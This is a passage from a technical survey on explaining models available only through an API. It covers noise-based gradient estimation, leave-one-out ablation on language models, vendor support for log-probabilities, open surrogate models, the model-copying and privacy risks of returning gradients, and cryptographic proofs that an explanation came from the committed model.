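With fewer queries than features, a user can only estimate the slopes. One approach adds random noise to every feature at once and measures how the noise goes together with the output:

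estimate = (1/(n·σ²)) × Σ_k f(x + z_k)·z_k.

Here n is the number of queries and each z_k is a list of Gaussian noise values with standard deviation σ. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves that the expected value of this estimate is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, which SmoothGrad estimates using the parameters. Unlimited queries would therefore yield the gradient of a smoothed model, which approaches that of the original only as σ shrinks.

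Single terms in the sum can be far from the true slope. In the two-unit network at (1, 1) with σ = 0.1, noise that raises x1 by 0.1 and leaves x2 unchanged gives a score of 3.8, so this term contributes 3.8 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 38 to the slope of x1. Noise that lowers x1 by 0.1 contributes −32. The average of the two is 3, the correct slope. Pairing each noise pattern with its opposite removes the large error caused by the score's overall level.

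A second error remains because all the features change at once, so each feature's effect adds error to the others' estimates. For a model that is linear across the noise, n such pairs leave an expected squared error of (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. With 784 features, reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient's length takes about 78,500 pairs, or 157,000 queries. Changing one feature at a time gives the exact answer with 785 queries. *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method for Black-Box Constrained Optimization* (2025) likewise finds lower variance for one-at-a-time differences when the step is small. Noise is useful only when the user can't make a query for each feature and will accept a rough answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising neural networks without gradients, warns against judging any reduction in variance without considering the queries it requires.

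Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the estimated gradient matches the true one for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values each. They used cosine similarity, which is 100% when two gradients point in the same direction and close to zero when they are unrelated. The similarity was 11.4% with 10,000 noisy copies and 20.5% with 100,000. Restricting the noise to one random block at a time raised the similarity to as much as 38.5%, with blocks a tenth of the size of the image. Part of the remaining difference may come from the smoothing rather than from too few queries.

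Maps based on estimated gradients nevertheless scored slightly better in deletion and insertion tests than maps based on true gradients, for all four gradient methods on all four networks. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-18, the deletion score improved from 11.9 to 10.3 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 62.2 to 64.8 (higher is better). Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoothing effect of the noise. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a good deletion score is not evidence that a method has recovered the gradient.

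### GEEX

GEEX, which Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, introduced, applies the same kind of estimate to Integrated Gradients. A direct approach would choose points along the line from the baseline to the input and estimate the gradient separately at each one. GEEX instead uses a new random position on the line for every query, so that queries at nearby positions support one another. For each query it does the following:

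1. Choose a random number α between 0 and 1 and take the point that far along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x.
2. Add Gaussian noise z to every feature and query the result.
3. Multiply the returned output by z/σ².

GEEX averages these products over all the queries and multiplies each feature's average by x_i − x′_i, its difference from the baseline. The noise patterns don't depend on the input, so a user can generate them once and reuse them.

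Cai and Wunder offer a proof that, with enough queries, GEEX's attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, but the proof omits an error that doesn't vanish when the noise has a fixed size. For the score x³, with a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and σ = 1, the true difference is 1, but GEEX's attribution approaches 4. The attributions add up to the difference between the smoothed model's outputs at the input and the baseline. This differs little from the true difference when the noise is small or the model is nearly linear, but the MNIST experiments used σ = 1.

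Those experiments allowed 5,000 queries for each explanation. The models were small convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and Inception v3 for ImageNet. Cai and Wunder deleted pixels in order of importance and recorded the average share of the model's original confidence lost, so a higher score is better. In the table, the estimated gradient is the noise-based estimate at the input alone, without the path or the multiplication.

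| Method | MNIST, pixels set to baseline | Fashion-MNIST, pixels set to baseline | ImageNet, pixels set to baseline | ImageNet, pixels set to Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
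| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX scored highest in every column among the methods that need only queries. On the small images it also narrowly beat Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's parameters. Cai and Wunder attribute this to GEEX's denser coverage of the path.

GEEX fell behind on ImageNet because the model has so many inputs. Inception v3 takes 268,203 values, so an estimate from 2,500 pairs of independent noise patterns would have an error about ten times as long as the gradient. Cai and Wunder therefore blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This improves the estimate of which areas matter but loses the slopes for single pixels. GEEX's score approached that of Integrated Gradients as the number of queries increased.

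The ImageNet baseline was a blurred copy of the image, and the first ImageNet test replaced pixels with values from that copy. Integrated Gradients and GEEX both multiply by a pixel's distance from its baseline value, so they give more weight to the pixels that the test changes most. SmoothGrad, which used exact gradients without this multiplication, did worse than random deletion. When Cai and Wunder replaced pixels with Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad's score rose to 0.856. GEEX's score of 0.795 therefore depends on the path and the baseline as well as the accuracy of the estimated gradients. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues also object that such scores rely on unnatural inputs.

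GEEX also shares a limit with Integrated Gradients. If we ignore the smoothing, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to both methods, so a positive score for income doesn't show that more income would help.

### Methods from 2025

Later methods move further from the gradient. *GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) replaces the input features with numerical stand-ins and estimates gradients with respect to those, so it works for any type of input, not only images. Its scores are unbiased estimates of Shapley values, so with repeated sampling they average out to the values that SHAP aims for. GEFA therefore uses queries to divide up a prediction, and its scores are not slopes of the original model.

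*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) addresses the unnatural inputs that random noise creates. Its method, FreeMCG, uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to produce realistic variations of the input. FreeMCG estimates how the output changes across these variations and weights the result by their covariance, which describes how the features vary together. The paper uses the result for attributions and for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would change the prediction.

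Weighting by covariance changes what the attributions mean. Suppose a credit model has a slope of 2 on income and ignores rent, but income and rent always rise together by equal amounts in realistic applications. With both variances equal to 1, the weighted gradient is (2, 2). This correctly describes how the credit score varies across realistic applications, but it gives rent as much weight as income. An auditor checking whether the model uses rent would wrongly conclude that it does.

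### What current services don't allow

OpenAPI needs a service that accepts inputs with very small changes, which ordinary image formats cannot store. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments, the sides of the box were 1/512 long by the tenth round, so no pixel moved by more than half that amount. Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 apart, so saving an altered image in that format would round every pixel back to its original value, and all 785 queries would return the same reply. In the first box, the changes are too large, and black pixels get negative values about half the time, which the format cannot store either. Credit data often include whole numbers, such as a count of missed payments, and a slope for such a feature describes a change that no applicant can make.

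Modern architectures often break the assumption of piecewise linearity. Cong and colleagues correctly count AlexNet, VGG and ResNet as piecewise linear, because these image networks are built from ReLUs, but a network with smooth activation functions has no region where a single linear formula holds. OpenAPI's equations then never agree exactly, although the mismatch shrinks faster than the box. If OpenAPI allows a small tolerance, it therefore eventually accepts a solution, which is a good finite-difference estimate of the gradient without OpenAPI's usual guarantee.

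A provider can also break the assumption by combining models. Suppose it averages the probabilities of two linear classifiers, one with log-odds x and the other with log-odds 3x. The slope of the combined log-odds is 2 at x = 0 and about 0.98 at x = 2, and changes continuously between those points. Averaging the log-odds instead would keep the combined model linear.

Many services return less than a full list of probabilities. A list of the top five classes is enough to explain one of them against another, as long as both stay on the list for every query, but a label alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues treated Google's Vision API as a service that returns only labels and replaced the missing probability with the distance between the predicted and correct labels in WordNet, a database that links related words. The resulting map shows what changes that distance, which may differ from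 what changes the model's confidence.

A provider may also make its replies unreliable on purpose. To the provider, a user estimating slopes looks much like an attacker searching for a small change that will fool the model, since both send many slightly altered inputs and compare the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that uses random choices to disturb the attacker's gradient estimates, which would also make an honest user's estimates less accurate. The user can detect random changes to the replies by repeating the original query several times, then repeat it again at the end to check whether the provider updated the model in the meantime. Neither check detects a distortion that is always the same for the same input.

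The lender needs fewer queries than someone explaining photographs. A credit model with 23 features, like those in the HELOC data, takes only 24 new queries per round, or 240 for ten rounds. If the API accepts fractional values and returns probabilities with six or more decimals, that is enough to measure the slopes. The lender should still query the model with changes the applicant could realistically make, since the slopes may hold only for small changes.

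## Explaining language models available only through an API

A user with only API access to a language model can't compute the embedding gradients that Pando tested, and query methods such as OpenAPI and GEEX don't recover them. Those methods need inputs that can change by tiny amounts and numerical outputs that show the effect, but commercial language models take whole tokens and return text, sometimes with the log-probabilities of a few tokens. The user can still remove or replace part of the text and measure how the answer changes.

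### Why small steps are impossible

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, lists text, images, audio and files as inputs, but not embeddings. The service looks up the embeddings after it receives the text. The smallest change a user can make to the word "used" is therefore to replace it with another token, which moves the embedding a long way.

An API user can't recover the gradient by swapping tokens. If each embedding has 4,000 numbers, the gradient at one token has 4,000 unknown components, and each swap gives only one equation for them. That equation holds only if the model is close to linear over the whole distance between the two embeddings, and the user can't write it down without knowing both.

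Even unlimited queries to an API would not be enough to determine a language model's gradient with respect to its embeddings. Suppose the provider multiplied every embedding by 10 and added a step that divides by 10 immediately after the lookup. The model would respond to every text the same way, but the gradient would be a tenth as large. This gradient depends on the implementation, as Grad-CAM's scores do, because the embeddings are an internal layer and not the model's input. Computing embedding gradients therefore requires access to the model's internals.

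Numbers written in the text are a partial exception. A user can change "monthly income 2,000" to "monthly income 2,010" and divide the change in the log-odds by 10 to get an average slope with respect to income. This interests an applicant more than a slope with respect to an embedding. But the model processes the digits as tokens, and its output may jump between neighbouring numbers, so the user should try several step sizes.

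### Which models return log-probabilities

The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" are enough to score a yes-or-no answer, because their difference is the log-odds. Whether a user can get both depends on the vendor and the model.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. It does not state this about GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6.1 Terra. For earlier models, sources conflict. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, states that neither the GPT-5 family nor Anthropic's Claude family gives users log-probabilities. But developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that they obtained them from several later GPT-5 models when they tested the API. The original GPT-5 models returned an error message saying that reasoning models don't support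 them.

These reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some let the user turn this off. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer's post, reports that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the answer also had to follow a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned them with the fixed format. According to OpenAI, users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol therefore probably returns no log-probabilities, while the three models that let users turn reasoning off might.

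| Model | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, for a list of likely tokens | Experiments by Chlenski and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (original) | No | Error message that developers quote |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes, with reasoning off and up to five alternatives | Developers' tests |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | For the chosen token; requests for two or more alternatives failed, though GPT-5.4 later returned 20 | Developers' tests |
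| GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Unconfirmed; users can turn reasoning off | OpenAI on the reasoning setting |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Probably not | Inferred from the reasoning setting |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI |
| Claude family | No | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes, for a list of likely tokens | Experiments by Chlenski and colleagues |

The last row covers only one Google model, so it doesn't show what newer Gemini models return. The developers ran their tests in the first half of 2026, and some of the failures looked like service faults rather than policy. Anyone planning an explanation should first send the exact model a short yes-or-no question and request the alternatives.

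If the API returns only the chosen token's probability p, the user can compute log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of that token against all the others. This is a good substitute when "yes" and "no" have nearly all the probability. However, if the user turns reasoning off to get these numbers, the explanation describes the model without its reasoning, which may give a different answer from the one the applicant received.

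### Leave-one-out ablation

If ℓ(x) is the log-odds for the full text x, leave-one-out ablation gives piece i the attribution

aᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without piece i).

A text with N pieces needs N + 1 queries. Suppose a lender asks a language model whether to approve a three-sentence loan application. Given the full text, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "yes" and 0.68 to "no", so the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are log(0.30/0.68) = −0.82.

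| Sentence removed | P(yes) | P(no) | Log-odds | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She earns 2,400 a month." | 0.12 | 0.86 | −1.97 | 1.15 |
| "She missed two payments last year." | 0.81 | 0.17 | 1.56 | −2.38 |
| "She has had the same job for nine years." | 0.25 | 0.73 | −1.07 | 0.25 |

The sentence about missed payments counted most against the applicant, and the model would have favoured approval without it. Her income and employment counted in her favour. These scores are exact for the three removals because they are measured effects, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of a change.

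Scores from removing sentences can still mislead about anything beyond the effect of each removal. If the application also contained "Her credit file shows two late payments", removing either sentence alone might change little, because the other would supply the same fact. Both would then score near zero even though the model relied on that fact. Removing the two sentences together avoids this problem. Deleting a sentence also isn't the same as changing the fact, since the model may treat an application that doesn't mention past payments as suspicious. An applicant who wants to know how a clean record would have affected the result needs a query with "She missed no payments last year."

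Chlenski and colleagues applied this procedure on a large scale, and it sometimes failed. A model may write its answer as "true", "True" or "TRUE", with or without a leading space, so they added up the probabilities of nine variants of each answer. Their hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens, and when a model was nearly certain, the opposite answer could be missing from the list. This affected between 0.2% and 9.4% of the answer scores in passages with true-or-false questions, depending on the model, and up to 51% in a harder task with three possible answers.

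Filling these gaps with an arbitrary low number is a bad idea. For GPT-4.1, the filled-in values made up 15% of the attributions but 81% of their variance. Chlenski and colleagues left such cases out of their two-answer tests. Someone explaining a single decision can do slightly better by reporting the attribution as "at least" or "at most" a certain size. This is possible because a missing token can't be more likely than the last one on the list, which limits the log-odds.

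Hosted models also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated all the removals, GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 from one run to the next, and at 0.891 with a run about two months earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical outputs in five repeats, but the correlation with its earlier run was 0.925, which suggests that the service had changed in between. A user should therefore send the full text and all the shortened versions in one session, repeat the full text to measure the noise, and record the date.

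Removing sentences takes relatively few queries. The true-or-false prompts had about eight pieces each, including the instructions and the question, so an explanation took about nine queries, compared with about 147 if single words had been removed instead.

### When only text comes back

Even if a model such as GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, users can explain a yes-or-no decision by running the model many times with and without part of the input. Suppose it approves a loan in 30 of 100 runs with the full application and in 80 of 100 runs without the missed payments. Removing the missed payments then raises the approval rate by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, users see an effect only when removing something reverses the decision.

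Longer answers need a different score, because two runs rarely produce the same words. The user picks one sentence of the answer to explain, removes a sentence from the prompt, has the model write new answers, and measures how well they preserve the chosen sentence. The user also scores several new answers to the full prompt as a baseline, since rewording alone lowers the score. Suppose the baseline answers average 0.92. If the average falls to 0.35 without one prompt sentence and to 0.90 without another, the attributions are 0.57 and 0.02, and the second may be noise.

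Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use two such scores. One turns sentences into embeddings and takes the highest cosine similarity between the chosen sentence and any sentence of the new answer. The other gives both texts to a classifier that judges whether the new answer entails or contradicts the chosen sentence, and computes

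e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a is the classifier's raw score for entailment and b its raw score for contradiction. This catches a reversed meaning that similar wording would hide. But it ignores the classifier's third option, "neutral". An answer that merely leaves the fact out can have equal scores for entailment and contradiction, and then gets 0.5 instead of 0.

Their own method, ESCI, avoids querying the model for each explanation. It works in two stages:

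1. Collect the target model's answers to many prompts and train a small network to recognise which prompts and answers belong together. The training contrasts real pairs with mismatched ones, using parts of prompts and parts of answers so that the network has to learn links between sentences.
2. Train a second network to choose prompt sentences. It does well if the chosen sentences fit the answer sentence being explained, the remaining ones don't, and it has chosen few.

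ESCI has about 181 million parameters, far fewer than the models it explains. Training it takes 20,000 queries, and later explanations take none. Rezaee and colleagues compare it with a text-only version of LIME that uses up to 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. This comparison favors ESCI because leave-one-out ablation takes far fewer queries than LIME. For their prompts, which averaged about 15 sentences, ablation takes 16 queries each, or 48 with three repeats. ESCI needs fewer queries than ablation with three repeats only after about 417 prompts.

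The faithfulness test used two open models, treated as closed, to write short biographies from lists of facts. Each model was then run on only the facts that a method had chosen, and again on only the facts the method had rejected. The faithfulness gap is the entailment score for the chosen facts minus the score for the rejected facts, so a larger gap is better.

| Method | Gap, Llama 3.1 8B | Gap, Gemma 2 9B |
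|---|---|---|
| Text-only LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between facts and answer | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

ESCI clearly beats random choice, but LIME, which queries the model about the prompt in question, does better on both models. The difference is much larger with cosine similarity, at about 0.30 for LIME and 0.02 for ESCI. Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI's gaps exceed those of the models' own explanations, which is true for Llama but false for Gemma under the entailment score.

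ESCI learns which sentences usually go together, so it could attribute an answer to a prompt sentence that fits the answer but had no effect on it. Rezaee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is observational, not causal. It is suited to screening thousands of similar texts. Removing sentences from the prompt and running the model again gives more direct evidence of why a single applicant was refused.

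Can text queries yield anything like a gradient? Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, try this with ZeroPrint, a method for detecting whether a service runs a copy of a known model. ZeroPrint replaces words in a prompt with similar ones and collects the answers. A separate public model turns each prompt and each answer into a list of 768 numbers. ZeroPrint then fits a matrix J so that

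change in answer ≈ J × change in prompt.

J resembles a Jacobian, but its slopes relate to the public model's embeddings, not those of the model under study. By default, ZeroPrint estimates J's 589,824 entries from only four altered versions of each prompt. Because the fitting method keeps the entries small, J predicts no change for any edit in a direction orthogonal to those four alterations.

ZeroPrint used 200 queries per model, including 20 repeats of each prompt to average out randomness. Given one pair of related models and one pair of unrelated ones, it would rate the related pair as more similar 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for a method with white-box access. Shao and colleagues therefore show that text carries some information about how a model responds to changes. They don't compare J with true gradients, and their method doesn't rank the words of a prompt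 by importance.

### Studying an open model instead

A surrogate model is a model that can be inspected, studied in place of one that can't. A lender might compute gradients on an open model such as Llama and present them as an explanation of GPT-4o's decision. That explanation is faithful only if the two models rely on the same parts of the text.

Chlenski and colleagues measured how closely answers and attributions agree across eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). Their main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages, and 27,516 removals of a single piece of a prompt, mostly sentences. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds of the answers and 0.451 for the attributions.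 For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 and 0.404.

An r² of 0.451 is well short of agreement, since random variation between runs would still allow at least 0.913 for every pair of models. If the models shared only their answers and their response to the type of piece removed (instructions, question or passage), regardless of what each sentence said, r² would still be 0.175. Most of that 0.175 comes from removing the question. For passage sentences alone, the observed median was 0.404, compared with 0.017 under the same assumption, so the models do share some of their evidence.

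The comparison between 0.718 and 0.451 is less informative than it looks. Suppose one model's log-odds for four passages with the answer "true" are 9, 9, 7 and 7, and another model's are 9, 7, 9 and 7. For four "false" passages, the numbers are the same with minus signs. Across all eight passages, r² is 0.97, but within either group it is zero. The overall r² is high only because the models agree on the answers. Attributions are differences between log-odds for the same question, so most of this effect cancels in them. Separating the passages by correct answer shows how much the effect matters.

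| Passages | Median r², log-odds | Median r², attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

In the last two rows, the models are more similar in which sentences affect their answers than in how confident they are. But selecting passages that both models get right narrows the range of the log-odds, which by itself tends to lower r², so this reversal is also weak evidence. Two models can still give the same answer and differ considerably in which sentences influenced it, with an r² between about 0.4 and 0.6 on this task.

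Agreement fell to 0.168 for the removal of single words. On WinoGrande, where a model chooses the word that completes a sentence, it was only 0.152 even for larger pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed closely on answers, with an r² of 0.84, but the changes in their log-odds after the instructions were rewritten had an r² of only about 0.1.

Models with similar internals don't necessarily have similar reasons for their outputs. Attention weights agreed strongly across the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's attributions (0.002). Attention has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. When the researchers ignored the attributions' signs, attention explained about 0.20 of the variation, partly because the question receives a lot of attention and also matters a great deal.

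### When a surrogate can be trusted

The results differ greatly between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues examined how well Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model, explains GPT-4o. For each prompt, they measured how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the third of prompts where this dependence was strongest, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In the top third, chance would give 29%, and picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%.

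This check needs only the open model, and it also worked for five other hosted models. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help find the prompts where the two models agreed on the most influential sentence. The check worked much better when the answer was "true" than when it was "false". A single sentence often states the fact that makes the answer "true", but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which removing sentences cannot reveal.

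Surrogates do worst when a hosted model makes a mistake that they don't, which is when an auditor most needs them. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the two shared the top sentence in 66% to 80% of the prompts that passed the check. When Qwen answered correctly, this fell to 40% to 49%. If a closed model refuses a loan that an open model would have approved, the open model is therefore poor evidence of the reason for the refusal.

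None of these experiments used gradients. Chlenski and colleagues compared removals in one model with removals in another, so using a gradient from an open model adds a second source of error, because the gradient may not match the open model's own removals. Rezaee and colleagues' biography task provides some evidence of this mismatch. The sentence with the highest Gradient × Input score was among the two that mattered most under leave-one-out ablation in only 25% of cases, compared with 49% for a version of Expected Gradients with a single baseline.

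The two errors don't combine in a predictable way. Suppose the gradient scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the open model's removals, and those have a correlation of 0.64 with the closed model's, which corresponds to the median r² of 0.404. The correlation between the gradient scores and the closed model's removals can then lie anywhere within

0.7 × 0.64 ± √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.64²)),

or from about −0.1 to nearly 1. If the two errors are unrelated, it is about 0.45, which means an r² of only 0.2. The only way to find out is to run removals on the closed model.

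If the closed model returns log-probabilities, a user can explain its output by removing parts of the input and measuring the effects. An open surrogate model is then useful mainly for reducing the number of queries. For a contract of 200 sentences, a user could rank the sentences using the surrogate's gradients, remove the top ten one at a time from the closed model's input, and report only the measured effects. This takes 11 queries instead of 201. Removing a random sample of the other sentences as well gives some idea of what the ranking missed.

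If the API doesn't return log-probabilities, the same plan works with repeated answers, but there is less reason to trust the open model's ranking. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude every model that returns only text, so their results don't show how well an open model stands in for Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

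## Getting gradients or model access from the provider

The provider has the parameters, so it can run the backward pass that its customers can't. It could return the gradient along with the prediction, which would give the lender exact slopes from a single query. Or it could let an auditor run computations on the model under controlled conditions. Both options are risky for the provider because gradients help a customer copy the model, and an auditor who can read the internals could leak them.

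### What gradients reveal about the model

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied how quickly a client who receives gradients can rebuild the model. One reply is enough for a linear model, because the gradient is the list of coefficients. If the provider instead returns the gradient of a probability p, the client can recover the coefficients by dividing it by p(1 − p). For the refused applicant, dividing (0.14, −0.21) by 0.076 × 0.924 gives the slopes of 2 and −3, apart from rounding.

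A network with a layer of ReLUs takes more replies, because each gradient describes only one linear region. The client therefore looks for places where the gradient changes. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the gradient is (3, 3) at (1, 1) and (1, 7) at (4, 1), so a unit must have switched somewhere in between. The client asks for the gradient at the midpoint, (2.5, 1), and gets (1, 7), which means that the switch lies in the first half. Further halving closes in on the switch at x1 = 2. The gradients on its two sides differ by

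(1, 7) − (3, 3) = (−2, 4) = −2 × (1, −2),

which is the unit's output weight times all of its input weights. A prediction is a single number, but a gradient has one number for every input, so one switch exposes the whole combination of weights at once.

The difference doesn't show on which side of the switch the unit is active. Milli and colleagues determine this for all the units together by solving linear equations built from the model's outputs at a few more points. Their networks have no bias terms, but if they did, the position of each switch would reveal them too.

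They prove that this works for networks with one hidden layer, provided that no unit's input weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights. This condition rules out layers with more units than inputs. With h hidden units, the client recovers a network that computes exactly the same function, with probability 1 − δ, after

O(h log(h/δ))

queries that each return an output and a gradient. In other words, the number of queries grows no faster than h × log(h/δ), and the number of inputs, d, doesn't matter.

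This is because the network has h(d + 1) unknown weights and each reply contains d + 1 numbers, so the client needs at least about h replies. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, which would take at least 100 replies with gradients or about 78,500 with predictions alone. The logarithm in the formula comes from searching for the switches.

The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, so Milli and colleagues also tried a general method that trains a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For the same kind of network on the photographs of CIFAR-10, it took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. With random noise as input on MNIST, 10 queries with gradients produced a copy with 84% accuracy, compared with 71% for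 10,000 queries without them. Returning SmoothGrad's averages instead of plain gradients offered almost no protection against copying.

The saving was smaller for larger networks. With VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy only about tenfold, and they helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11. Part of the saving comes from counting queries rather than the numbers returned. Ten gradients for 28-by-28 images contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 replies with ten probabilities each contain 10,000. A provider that wants to prevent copying should therefore limit both the number of queries and the amount of information it returns.

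How much more a provider reveals by returning gradients depends on what its API already returns. If the API returns precise probabilities, a client can already estimate the gradient, so returning it only makes copying faster. For a credit model with 23 features, it replaces 24 queries with one, but a model that can be copied with so few extra queries was already poorly protected. A provider whose API returns only labels reveals more by adding gradients, because labels never show the overall size of the slopes. Such a provider could limit explanations to one per genuine application. This would block the search for switches, which needs inputs the client chooses, but not the training method, which works with ordinary inputs.

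### What gradients reveal about the training data

Gradients can also help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the records came from a hospital, that would reveal that the person had been a patient. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *Exploiting Transparency Measures for Membership Inference*, trained a separate network to make this guess from a model's gradients. They assumed that the attacker already knew whether some other records had been in the training data, which favours the attacker.

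The leak comes mainly from the gradient's size, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. Models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on, and the gradient of a probability shrinks as confidence rises. A decision tree given only the size of the gradient did nearly as well on shopping and hospital records as a network given the whole gradient, and slightly better on CIFAR-100 photographs.

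The danger varied greatly between models. It grew roughly in proportion to overfitting, which Shokri and colleagues measured as the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. All the attacks did poorly on CIFAR-100. None beat guessing on a set of census records with 24 features and two classes, where the model barely overfitted. A credit model with 23 features and two outcomes probably resembles the census model more than the others, though a provider should measure its overfitting before relying on that.

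An attacker with both the gradient and the full list of probabilities did not do significantly better than an attacker with only one of them. Adding gradients to an API that already returns probabilities therefore increases this risk very little.

The attacks did much worse when Shokri and colleagues rescaled the gradients to a common size, so a provider could defend against them by returning only the relative sizes of the slopes. The refused applicant would still learn that a unit of debt counts one and a half times as much as a unit of income, but not how much debt to pay off to get the loan. The gradient of the log-odds may also leak less, because it doesn't shrink with confidence in this way. It would still leak something if the hidden units also flatten out, as they do in the networks that Shokri and colleagues attacked.

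### Checking an explanation from the provider

A client cannot tell from the reply alone whether an explanation came from the model that made the decision. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) describes a bank that refuses a loan and has an incentive to give an explanation the applicant cannot contest, because a true one might be evidence of discrimination in court. As long as the model is secret, the bank could decide with one model and explain with another, or replace the model after an audit. With a method such as LIME, it could also choose settings that make a discriminatory decision look harmless.

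A client that can send its own queries, such as a lender, can use two of them to test a gradient the provider reports. The lender changes every feature by a small random amount and compares the actual change in the log-odds with the change the gradient predicts. If the replies are exact and both inputs lie in the same linear region, a wrong gradient has probability zero of passing. But most applicants can't send queries, and the test also fails if the provider uses one model for test queries and another for real applications.

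*ExpProof* addresses this with two cryptographic tools. Before taking any applications, the provider publishes a commitment, which is a string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation. The proof shows the recipient that the provider computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights, and reveals nothing more about them than the prediction and the explanation already do.

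Yadav and colleagues built their system for LIME, which uses randomly altered copies of the input. The provider could cheat by choosing these copies itself, so it commits to one random number, the customer sends another, and the two together determine the copies. The proof checks that LIME's fitted coefficients solve the fitting problem, which takes less computation than repeating the fit.

For standard LIME on fully connected ReLU networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 kilobytes in size. The server had 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 refusals would take 25 hours on one such server, and a bank could split the work among a few. Yadav and colleagues didn't test gradients. A gradient requires no altered copies of the input and no fitting, so its proof should be easier to produce than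 LIME's for the same network.

A valid proof rules out substitution and errors in the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the method is faithful or the committed model is fair. It is still useful to an applicant who suspects the bank of inventing its reasons.

More recent work extends such proofs to other claims. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a provider commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can then request any function of the data and weights, including a gradient, with a proof that the provider computed it correctly.

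For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove to an auditor that its committed weights achieve a stated result on public text, without revealing anything else about the weights or activations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) provides only a statistical guarantee that its checks detect replies from a different model, with a small probability of error for specified distributions of models and queries.

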